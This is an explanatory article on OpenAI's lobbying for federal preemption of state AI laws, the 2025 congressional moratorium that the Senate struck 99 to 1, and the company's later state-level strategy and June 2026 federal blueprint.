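# OpenAI's push for federal preemption of state AI laws and the 2025 moratorium fight

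## What OpenAI asked the federal government for in March 2025

Since March 2025 OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, has been asking the US federal government to override state laws on artificial intelligence. The United States has no general federal law on AI, and state legislatures have passed their own laws on subjects ranging from deepfakes (faked images, audio or video of real people) to the safety of the most capable models. AI companies call the result a "patchwork" of differing state laws that apply to one product at once. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the proposal. OpenAI had asked for something different about two months before that proposal. Under its plan, developers could choose to open their models to federal testing, and in exchange the government would shield them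 from certain state safety rules.

### Federal preemption

Lawyers call such an override federal preemption. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" even when state law conflicts with it. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer for legislators, distinguishes express from implied preemption. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation states which state laws it displaces, and implied when courts infer the displacement from a federal law's structure and purpose. Courts find field preemption, one form of implied preemption, when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that states have no room to regulate. The Supreme Court has held this of fields such as nuclear safety and locomotive equipment. Courts find conflict preemption, the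 other form, when nobody can obey both laws or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

Preemptive laws also differ in how much they leave to the states. Under a federal floor, Congress sets minimum requirements and adds a savings clause that lets states impose stricter ones (Duke University, 2022). Under a ceiling, states may not go beyond the federal standard. AI companies that complain of a patchwork of state laws want a ceiling, since a floor would still let fifty legislatures add stricter rules. In the long-standing debate over broad preemption, Adkins and colleagues write, supporters point to uniform rules and the expertise of federal agencies, while opponents value policy experiments in the states and state courts' role in compensating injured people.

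The president cannot preempt state law by executive order alone, as Makenzie Holland noted in TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*. A federal agency can preempt state law through regulation, but only within powers that Congress has given it, and Congress had passed no general AI statute that an agency could use. OpenAI acknowledged in footnote 5 of its March 2025 submission that preemption of existing or prospective state laws "will require an act of Congress". When President Trump announced an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, a commentator in the National Law Review argued that OpenAI's footnote might already have undermined the order's legal foundation. The order directed officials to prepare recommendations for legislation, and in March 2026 the White House was still asking Congress to preempt state laws, according to Freshfields' *White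 House Publishes AI Legislative Framework to Preempt State AI Regulation* (2026).

### The fight over SB 1047

OpenAI had once asked for substantial federal regulation. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to set up a licensing agency for AI and require independent audits, according to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era*. Congress did neither. In California, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their systems, take "reasonable care" to keep a model from causing a catastrophe, and send a statement of compliance to the state's attorney general. Companies that failed to comply would have risked lawsuits and civil penalties, according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI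 says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, opposed SB 1047 mainly on national security grounds in a letter of 21 August 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). The bill dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. Kwon argued that federal agencies have the expertise to manage these, and that states competing for the same scarce specialists would only dilute it. He also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. He said states could still legislate on bias in hiring and on deepfakes, and help build data centers and power plants.

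Wiener replied that OpenAI did not "criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). That is nearly right, though Kwon did object to the bill giving enforcement of the safety protocols to the attorney general and a new state board. He did not object to what developers would have to put in the protocols. In place of SB 1047 he wanted "a clear federal framework of AI regulations", and he named bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that autumn, and by the following March OpenAI was no longer asking for federal regulations.

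### The exchange OpenAI proposed

Trump had rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI and told officials to write an "AI Action Plan", and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited suggestions from the public until 15 March 2025. The official page at NITRD, the federal research programme that helped run the consultation, holds 10,068 responses. OpenAI's vice president of global affairs submitted a fifteen-page response on 13 March (Lehane, 2025). The first of its five chapters, little more than a page long, is on preemption, followed by chapters on export controls, copyright, infrastructure and the government's own use of AI.

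Lehane proposed a "tightly-scoped framework for voluntary partnership" between the government and AI companies. The Commerce Department would oversee it in coordination with the White House "AI Czar", perhaps by "reimagining" the US AI Safety Institute. The institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was the part of the department that tested frontier models. Companies would get a single "front door" to the federal government. The institute or its successor would also compare American models with foreign ones, check the foreign models for back doors, and coordinate technical standards for evaluating and safeguarding frontier models.

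The proposal is vaguest about what companies would have to give. Lehane wrote of government "receiving learnings and access, where appropriate", and of testing on the secure premises of federal agencies. He said more plainly in his Axios interview that the remodelled institute could test models in return for liability protection. But the chapter doesn't list the models a participant must submit or set any consequence for a model that does badly.

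The benefits to companies are more concrete. Participants would receive classified intelligence about threats, tools to reduce national security risks such as cyberattacks, an easier path to government contracts, and strong protections for any information they shared. They would also get "liability protections", including preemption of state regulations "that focus on frontier model security". Lehane gave one example, SB 1047. That bill had never become law, so OpenAI was in effect asking for protection from similar bills in the future.

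Lehane explained the logic of the trade in a Bloomberg interview that Insurance Journal republished. He said part of the incentive to cooperate ought to be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff", which he expected to be much worse than anything at the federal level. The incentive works only if companies that stay out remain subject to state law. If Congress had exempted every company, as the later ten-year moratorium would have done, developers would have had one less reason to let the government test their models.

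OpenAI's plan would be an unusual form of preemption because it would displace state law only for companies that signed up. In the field preemption cases that Adkins and colleagues describe, federal law displaces state law across a subject, such as nuclear safety, for everyone who works in it. A voluntary programme also gives courts very little basis for inferring preemption, because it imposes no federal duty that a state law could contradict. Congress would have to write the exemption expressly into the statute.

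### How much state law OpenAI wanted to displace

The chapter is inconsistent about its scope. It opens by offering the private sector "relief from the 781 and counting proposed AI-related bills" in the states, a patchwork that Lehane said "risks bogging down innovation". But the actual request, at the end of the chapter, is for relief only from frontier-security rules, and only for participating companies.

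*What does OpenAI really want from Trump?* (Nguyen, 2025), a report for The Verge, cited a count of 893 AI bills in 48 states. Other trackers had different counts that month, and such counts may not measure any real burden. The bills were not all about frontier safety. They also dealt with political deception, sexual images made without consent and the running of utilities during natural disasters, and one would have encouraged schools to use AI to search their libraries for objectionable content. Exempting a frontier developer from a future bill like SB 1047 would not affect any of these.

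On a narrow reading, the request matches Kwon's 2024 letter, which left frontier safety to the federal government and deepfakes and hiring to the states. This reading is better supported because it follows the only sentence that specifies what Congress should preempt. But the same bullet point also allows a broader reading. It begins with a demand that the government "guarantee" that state legislation does not undermine America's lead in innovation, and the phrase "liability protections including preemption" implies other protections that Lehane did not spell out. Some readers took the request to be broad. Axios reported that Lehane wanted protection from "dozens" of state AI laws, and Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who supported the request, wrote in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) that preemption could eliminate the pending bills "instantly".

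### The argument from China

OpenAI justified these requests mainly by citing competition with China. Lehane took the release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a sign that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". He listed "regulatory arbitrage" created by American states among China's advantages. He argued that states are seeking to pass industry-wide AI laws, some of them modeled on the European Union's, and that such laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. As a result, he said, American companies bear compliance costs that their Chinese rivals escape, and the laws may also reduce the quality and amount of training data available to American developers.

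Lehane did not estimate these costs and, in this passage, named no state law that imposes them. The laws he described also differ from the ones he asked Congress to preempt. Industry-wide statutes on the European model and rules about training data would mostly remain in force under an exemption limited to frontier security. His point about enforcement applies to binding federal law too, which would also be easier to enforce against American companies than foreign ones, so it is an argument against mandatory rules at any level of government. It is consistent with a voluntary scheme but hard to reconcile with the federal regulation that Kwon had called for in 2024.

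Dean Ball, then at the libertarian Mercatus Center, gave Nguyen a more tactical explanation. He said the frontier labs, and nearly everyone else promoting policy in Washington, felt that China was "a good way to get people to pay attention".

### What the other companies wanted

Some of OpenAI's competitors asked for broader preemption than it did. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) called for federal preemption of state laws "that affect frontier AI models". This is broader than OpenAI's wording because a law about hiring software can affect a frontier model without focusing on its security. Google also did not make preemption conditional on participation in any program. But it wanted federal legislation to create "a unified national framework" for these models, and it was open to federal rules for particular uses of AI, as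 long as they did not make developers responsible for other people's misuse, according to Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*.

Meta wanted federal law to override any state law at odds with the administration's "pro-innovation agenda", as quoted in Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. The proposal was not limited to frontier models, and it would judge state laws by whether they fit one president's policy. But state law was a side issue for Meta. Casey Newton, who read the submission for Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, found that most of it argued against restrictions on models that anyone may download.

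Microsoft did not mention preemption, according to Obsolete. It focused on electricity, access to public data and worker training, and it supported laws against deepfake fraud, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. Companies other than AI developers also asked for preemption, including Uber and the bank JPMorgan Chase, PYMNTS reports.

The closest comparison is with Anthropic (2025), the OpenAI rival that makes the Claude models. Anthropic also wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, test powerful models for national security risks, and share threat intelligence with the labs. OpenAI asked for relief from state law in return for its cooperation, but Anthropic did not. Anthropic added that if evidence showed critical national security risks, developers "should be required" to test for them, a possibility OpenAI did not raise.

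TechNet, a trade association whose members included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, suggested a moratorium on state legislation about frontier model development "until national standards are adopted", according to Obsolete. This was the closest proposal to what Congress would soon attempt.

### Preempting something with nothing

Ball, who had written a good deal about preemption, told Nguyen that OpenAI's version "confuses me a little bit". Nguyen added that federal law commonly displaces state law, but that OpenAI had proposed no national framework to replace the laws it wanted gone, which is probably what confused him. She found nothing in the submission about how AI should be governed, or whether it should be. Some in Congress who favored preemption had the same worry. "We can't preempt something with nothing," Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-chair of the House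 task force on AI, had said in February.

Nguyen's version is a little too strong. Lehane did propose some notion of governance, including an institution, a testing programme and technical standards for frontier models. Footnote 5 also means that no state law would be preempted until Congress passed a statute, which could itself impose binding duties. Congress can also legally preempt state laws without replacing them. Roberts, the lawyer who backed OpenAI's request, noted that Congress could set federal standards for frontier models or keep the states out without setting any. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 is at least a partial precedent, since it barred states from regulating air fares while Congress was giving up federal control of fares as well.

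But that act concerned prices, and airlines remained under federal safety regulation. OpenAI wanted relief from state safety rules, where no federal requirement existed, and it described its substitute as "purely voluntary". Meyer (2025) observed in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, published on the day of the submission, that the framework "would not set rules". A developer could join, gain an exemption from any future state law like SB 1047, and owe the public no enforceable duty of care under either the state law or the federal programme. Lehane did not ask Congress to make the tests mandatory for companies that took the exemption, which would have closed that gap.

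## The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill and OpenAI's part in it

### Altman before the Senate

On 8 May 2025, eight weeks after OpenAI sent its proposals to the White House, Sam Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. The chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, wanted to limit state AI laws. In his opening statement, Cruz praised what he described as a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes, which Congress passed in 1998 so that states would not fragment online commerce. He promised a bill to "prevent needless state overregulation".

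Altman's prepared statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), did not mention state laws. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming asked him what a patchwork of state laws would do to American competitiveness. "I think it would be quite bad," he answered, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). He said it was "very difficult to imagine" how OpenAI would comply with "50 different sets of regulation", and that "one federal framework that is light touch" seemed "important and fine".

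Altman said little about what should be in that framework. When Cruz asked how harmful a government-run "heavy-handed prior approval" process would be, Altman said it would be "disastrous", though in 2023 he had urged Congress to set up a licensing agency, which is a kind of prior approval. But when Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, adding that he had become more afraid of policy going too far. He agreed with Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota that rules should depend on risk. Asked about voluntary evaluations, he called external testing a critical part of OpenAI's process.

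Cruz ended by asking the witnesses whether they would support "a 10 year learning period" on comprehensive state regulation, or some form of federal preemption. Altman replied that he wasn't sure what a ten-year learning period meant, but that a single federal approach with a light touch "sounds great to me". His answer was closer to supporting preemption than a moratorium. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, seems to have understood the learning period better. He linked it to an op-ed Cruz had co-written the year before and spoke of "giving the country time".

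The Associated Press later made Altman's part look more direct than it was. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reported that some tech leaders welcomed the moratorium after Cruz floated it, and that Altman told Cruz how hard it would be to comply with 50 sets of rules. In the transcript, Altman says this to Lummis, well before Cruz raises the idea of a ten-year moratorium. The remark shows that Altman disliked a patchwork of state rules, but he was not responding to the moratorium.

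### The House text

That same month, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a moratorium into the budget bill that carried Trump's tax cuts. It was easy to miss, because it was 291 pages into a 1,116-page bill, in section 43201(c) (The Register, *Trump's budget bill would kill state-level AI regulations*). Tech Policy Press reported that the rest of the section directed the Commerce Department to spend money on modernising its computer systems with commercial AI.

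The version that the House passed would have barred state and local governments, for ten years after enactment, from enforcing any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce", as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper. Because the ban was on enforcement, it applied to existing laws as well as future ones. States could have kept their AI statutes but not enforced them until 2035.

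The moratorium had few exceptions. One covered state laws that remove legal impediments to AI or speed up its adoption. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, House Republicans added another shortly before the vote, for laws that impose criminal penalties. This made a law's survival depend on its type of penalty rather than the harm it addressed. Several states, including Texas and California, had acted against deceptive AI-generated election media, some through criminal law and others through civil liability. The exception would have spared only the criminal statutes, and it would not have helped a bill like SB 1047, which relied on lawsuits and civil penalties.

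The moratorium put state laws on a wide range of subjects at risk. *Congress might block state AI laws for a decade*, a TechCrunch guide by Bellan and Zeff (2025), lists California's AB 2013, which makes companies disclose the data they train on; Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians against AI impersonation; and New York's RAISE Act, a frontier AI safety bill then awaiting the governor's signature. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* also lists new laws on hiring, housing and government benefits.

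The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. The vote is weak evidence of support for the moratorium, because members were voting on Trump's entire tax and immigration package.

### Why the Senate tied the moratorium to broadband

Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and Republicans had 53 seats. They were therefore using budget reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass by simple majority. But the Byrd Rule excludes provisions that are "extraneous" to the federal budget from such bills. The House text was vulnerable because a ban on enforcing state laws neither raises nor spends federal money. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio told the Associated Press that "you can't have a patchwork of 50 states", but even he was unsure that the ban could get through Senate procedure (Fortune, 2025).

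Cruz's solution, in his June version, was to make compliance with the moratorium a condition for receiving money from BEAD, the $42 billion federal programme that pays for broadband networks. He also renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause". The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, concluded that this version complied with the Byrd Rule, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington.

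The change satisfied a procedural rule, but it also made the moratorium optional for states. The House text was federal preemption because it would have overridden state AI laws everywhere. Under the Senate text, a state could refuse the money and keep enforcing its AI laws. If California or New York had done so, companies would still have faced a patchwork of state laws, including the ones they most wanted to escape.

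How many states would have refused the condition depended on how much money they stood to lose. On 25 June Cruz released another revision, which he said applied the condition only to a new $500 million in BEAD funding. Bellan and Zeff found that the text also threatened broadband money the government had already committed to states, and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said the same. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the Democratic side, describes the revised language as holding $42 billion "hostage". Spread evenly over fifty states, $500 million comes to $10 million each and $42 billion to $840 million each. Many legislatures could have turned down $10 million, but very few could have given up $840 million, especially with projects already planned around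 it.

The revision also let states keep "tech-neutral" laws that happen to affect AI, such as general consumer protection and intellectual property statutes. It is unclear how much state law this would have preserved. Preemption bills often exempt "generally applicable" laws, and the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* finds very little agreement among experts on what the phrase means in this context.

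### The compromise and its collapse

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick campaigned for the moratorium on social media, and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios praised the idea. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, promoted it on X. But Republicans could lose only three of their own senators and still pass the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025), and at least four had expressed reservations. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Josh Hawley of Missouri had vowed to remove the provision. Rick Scott of Florida wanted to let states innovate, and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin thought ten years "might be a little long".

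Cruz went to Blackburn, whose state had passed the ELVIS Act to protect Nashville's musicians. Over the last weekend of June they agreed on a weaker version of the moratorium, which would last five years and exempt laws such as those on child safety and the imitation of artists' voices. Cruz said Trump called it "a terrific agreement". But critics noticed that the exemptions were qualified, so states might still have been unable to enforce AI rules that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. An AI company could presumably have used that phrase to challenge the laws Blackburn meant to save.

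On the evening of Monday 30 June, Blackburn abandoned the deal, citing "problems with the language", and joined Cantwell in an amendment to strike the whole provision. Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, joined them. Cruz withdrew the compromise and suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of individual positions. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote, Axios reported. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 after four the next morning, during a session of amendment votes that lasted more than a day. Cruz voted for it. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the wider budget bill, cast the only vote against it.

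The Senate then passed the bill without the moratorium by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. The House accepted the Senate's version on 3 July, and Trump signed it the next day.

### Why 99 senators voted against it

The margin exaggerates the opposition. Once the deal had collapsed, senators who liked the moratorium could achieve nothing by voting for it, and would have gone on record against a large part of the Republican Party in the states. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Jim Steyer, an opponent of the moratorium who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, also said that "just hours earlier it looked like the moratorium might have survived".

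The seat count also suggests the contest was close. Democrats and their allies had 47 seats, so they needed four Republicans to strike the provision. They had Blackburn, Hawley and Collins, and probably Scott. If the compromise had kept Blackburn's support and won Scott's, the provision might have stayed in.

Republican state officials made the moratorium politically harder to support. Seventeen Republican governors opposed it, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been Trump's press secretary. Legislators from all 50 states and 40 state attorneys general also opposed it. The conservative Heritage Foundation argued that the moratorium would stop states from protecting their citizens. Support did not follow party lines either. A spokesman for Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, told the IAPP that Polis supported a moratorium.

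Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also lobbied senators. One of them was Megan Garcia, who had sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her son to kill himself. In a letter, she described the moratorium as a licence to sell dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability".

On the floor, Blackburn mainly argued that Congress had failed to legislate on privacy and deepfakes. "But you know who has passed it?" she asked. "It is our states." Her states' rights argument also depended on the lack of a federal alternative, which had already troubled some Republicans who favoured preemption. Cruz had got the moratorium past the parliamentarian by attaching it to BEAD broadband grants, but this gave senators from states that wanted the grants a second reason to object.

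The budget bill was also a poor way to pass the moratorium. It could not be filibustered, but Trump wanted to sign it by 4 July, and neither he nor the Republican leaders had much reason to risk its tax cuts for an AI provision. In the House, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene threatened to vote against the whole bill if the moratorium remained. The House had first passed the bill by only 215 to 214, so party leaders had to take her threat seriously.

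### What OpenAI said and did

OpenAI's leaders commented again during the Senate negotiations in June. Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that the "current patchwork approach" to AI regulation "isn't working" and would get worse. He linked this to the race with China and quoted Vladimir Putin, whom he said he wouldn't "typically quote", as saying that the winner will determine the direction of the world. In the last week of June, Altman told the podcast Hard Fork that a patchwork across the states "would probably be a real mess". He favoured some adaptive regulation of the biggest existential risks, but worried that the technology would move past detailed rules if lawmakers spent three years writing them.

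Bellan and Zeff, who reported both statements, listed Altman among the moratorium's supporters, along with Luckey and Andreessen. The evidence is weaker for Altman than for the other two. Luckey publicly asked Republicans to keep the provision, which he called "absolutely critical" for the country's future, and Andreessen shared posts advocating it. In the remarks that Bellan and Zeff quote, Altman and Lehane attack the patchwork of state laws but do not ask senators to vote for anything. Still, the patchwork was the main argument for the moratorium, and two of OpenAI's most prominent executives repeated it in the weeks when the Senate was deciding, so it is fair to say that they lent the moratorium public support. But neither those remarks nor Altman's testimony is a formal endorsement of the House or Senate text.

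Other companies were more visible in the lobbying. In June, Bloomberg Government described the ban as a top priority for Meta and for Andreessen's firm, and quoted a Microsoft vice president warning of "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security". After the vote, its article *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) again named Microsoft and Meta. The June article does not mention OpenAI, but it reports that companies mostly left the lobbying to trade associations such as the Chamber of Commerce and INCOMPAS, so OpenAI's absence from it is weak evidence that the company stayed out. OpenAI belonged to TechNet, a trade association that had suggested a narrower moratorium in March.

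Lobbying disclosures do not settle what part OpenAI played in the moratorium. According to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending* (2025), OpenAI's for-profit company spent $620,000 on federal lobbying from April to June 2025, up from $560,000 the quarter before, on topics including AI and copyright. Its nonprofit parent spent another $150,000, on AI research and development. Both sums were small compared with Meta's $5.8 million. Axios reports that Anthropic, which spent $910,000, did lobby on the AI provisions in the reconciliation bill. This is the clearest disclosure from a frontier developer, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the moratorium.

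Axios mentions no such entry for OpenAI, but the company's lobbyists may still have worked on the bill, since OpenAI describes its lobbying in very general terms. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers October to December 2025, lists $890,000 in spending and "specific lobbying issues" such as "Artificial intelligence, copyright", but names no bill. A filing this general would not show whether OpenAI had campaigned for the moratorium or done no work on it.

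Some critics blamed the tech industry as a whole. In *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes*, an analysis for the campaign group Issue One, Minkin wrote that "Big Tech" pushed the moratorium, and listed OpenAI among eight companies that together spent $36 million on lobbying in the first half of 2025. OpenAI spent $1.2 million of that, 44 percent more than a year earlier. The total covers all of the companies' lobbying, including on tax and TikTok, and Minkin offers no evidence of what OpenAI did about the moratorium. OpenAI's position was clearer by August, when Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) named it first among the firms preparing another attempt to block state AI laws.

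### How the moratorium differed from OpenAI's request

In March, OpenAI had asked the Trump administration to shield companies that joined a federal partnership from state rules on frontier model security. The moratorium would have covered far more laws and protected far more companies. It would have benefited frontier developers, but also landlords who screened tenants with software and hospitals that used AI to write to patients. A letter from California members of Congress gave the hospital example, since California requires disclosure when AI is used to communicate with patients (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025).

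The two proposals overlapped on frontier safety laws, where the moratorium was better for OpenAI. Under the March plan, a developer would have had to open its models to government testing to get the exemption, though Lehane had defined that duty loosely. The House text would have granted the exemption without requiring anything in return. The Senate version involved an exchange between the federal government and the states. AI companies would have benefited whenever a state took the broadband money, without giving up anything.

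The March plan also proposed a federal testing institute and technical standards, but the moratorium included nothing similar. The only federal AI programme in the House section was for updating the Commerce Department's own computers. Altman had asked for one federal framework to replace fifty state ones, but the moratorium would have removed the state frameworks without creating a federal one. Cruz was also hostile to the kind of institution OpenAI had in mind. At the May hearing he mocked government guidance documents on AI as "something out of Orwell" and said that "standards" was often a code word for regulations.

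Nothing in the operative clause made the pause depend on Congress passing a national law, though a supporter could argue that it would give Congress time to write one, which is roughly what Smith had told Cruz. Ten years is also a long time by OpenAI's own forecast. In his written testimony, Altman said the company was confident of reaching artificial general intelligence, which he loosely defined as a system that can tackle complex problems "at human level, in many fields", before Trump leaves office. If Altman was right, the House text would have kept states from enforcing their AI laws for more than six years after Trump's term ends in January 2029, even if Congress had passed none of its own.

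## How OpenAI's position changed after the vote

### The letter to Governor Newsom

The Senate vote left state AI laws in force, and California's legislature was considering another, SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047. On 11 August 2025, six weeks after the vote, Lehane wrote to Governor Newsom with a proposal that did not depend on Congress. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), he asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with the state's requirements if it signed a "parallel regulatory framework" such as the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, or made a "safety-oriented agreement" with a federal agency such as CAISI.

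OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would sign the European code, and it had already committed to letting CAISI test its models for capabilities relevant to national security. It would therefore have met California's requirements, whatever they turned out to be, without doing anything new. The bargain was much the same as the one OpenAI had offered the White House in March, although it was not preemption because California would have deferred to the other rules by choice. Lehane did not say what a federal agreement would have to contain, so California might have accepted one that required less than its own law.

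He argued that federal bodies could carry out tests that "a state simply cannot do", because some of them need sensitive information and national security expertise. That is a good reason for states not to test models themselves, but a weaker one for excusing a company from publishing its safety plans or reporting accidents, which a state can demand without secret information. In a post presenting the letter, OpenAI (2025) also asked California to spare start-ups the burden of rules designed for bigger companies, arguing that large firms "can absorb those costs", which rather undercut the case for sparing OpenAI itself.

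### New attempts in Washington

Republicans in Congress tried again in November. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said party leaders were circulating language for the annual defence bill that would ban enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Trump supported the idea on social media, demanding "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". But the filibuster applies to defence bills, so Republicans could not pass one alone. Senator Schatz called the proposal a "poison pill", and Congress left it out of the bill.

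Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their BEAD money, a penalty like Cruz's from the summer. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, but Colorado replaced the act with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Governor Polis, who signed the replacement, had supported the 2025 moratorium and may have needed little persuading. At the end of November 2026, the task force had still not obtained a court ruling.

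On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Congress has not enacted it. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. According to Broadband Breakfast, the statement was still a proposal in late November.

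That June, Jung (2026) of the think tank TechFreedom argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption would take a bipartisan compromise, even with all three branches of the federal government involved. The repeated failures support that argument. Republicans had so far offered Democrats very little in exchange for giving up state laws.

### Reverse federalism

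By the spring of 2026 OpenAI was working through the states instead. Lehane called the plan "reverse federalism" in a May interview with Politico, *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026). Several large states would pass frontier safety laws that "mirror each other", creating a national standard in practice even if Congress did nothing. California and New York had enacted such laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and OpenAI had just endorsed a third, Illinois's SB 315.

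Lehane said that a federal law would be preferable, but that states like California would regulate AI anyway, and the only question was "what kind" of regulation they would choose. He compared the plan to the technology industry's approach to data privacy, in which lobbyists had secured nearly identical laws in many states while Congress failed to pass one. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as favoring the industry, particularly because they prevented people from suing over violations. Lehane said that OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules this time, partly to reassure a public that was turning against AI.

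Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode AI, told Politico that OpenAI had worked to weaken both SB 1047 and SB 53, and had then pressed New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, to bring the RAISE Act closer to California's law. Calvin is an opponent of OpenAI, which had subpoenaed him over his work on SB 53, but Lehane also said that the company's lobbyists had been particularly successful in shaping SB 53 and the RAISE Act through the governors' offices. Newsom's spokesperson denied that anyone had "an outsized seat at this table". OpenAI later said it had "supported" SB 53, without mentioning that it had asked Newsom for a way around the state's requirements while the legislature was still considering the bill.

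OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315 in Illinois is harder to explain as an attempt to weaken the rules. The bill requires outside audits, which the other two laws do not, and Calvin had expected OpenAI to ask Illinois to drop them. He called the endorsement something like "a deliberate reset". But in April OpenAI had also backed another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would limit when people can sue developers over catastrophes such as 100 deaths or a billion dollars in property damage. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), a developer would be protected if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. A negligent developer that had published those reports could therefore have escaped liability.

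### Leading the Future

OpenAI's critics also point to its president, Greg Brockman, who is one of the funders of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that favours federal preemption. Super PACs are political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Politico reports that by May 2026 the network had spent well over $1 million to defeat the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, who was running for the US House.

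OpenAI says it does not direct the group. Brockman is free to spend his own money, and his donations do not establish company policy. But they give reason to doubt how firmly OpenAI's leaders support the state laws it has endorsed. The company was promoting the RAISE Act as a model for Congress while a group its president helped fund was trying to defeat the congressional campaign of the act's sponsor.

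### The June 2026 blueprint

On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a plan for the federal half of reverse federalism. Altman promoted it on Capitol Hill the next day, in meetings with leaders of both parties, according to Semafor. In OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company proposed that Congress take the requirements shared by the California, New York and Illinois laws as a foundation and add to them. Developers would have to:

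- evaluate their models for severe risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and progress towards recursive self-improvement (AI that speeds up the development of better AI), and put safeguards in place;
- publish their safety frameworks, along with reports on how they apply them;
- hire an independent auditor every year, if they are large;
- report critical safety incidents;
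- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
- refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers.

Companies that broke these rules would face "enforceable consequences", which OpenAI did not specify. It also wrote that liability law should not give developers "blanket safe harbors". That partly conflicts with its support for SB 3444 in April, though the Illinois bill attached conditions to its protection.

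CAISI would become a permanent institution with its own funding and authority. Once it had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes, but it could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would make the final decision and publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

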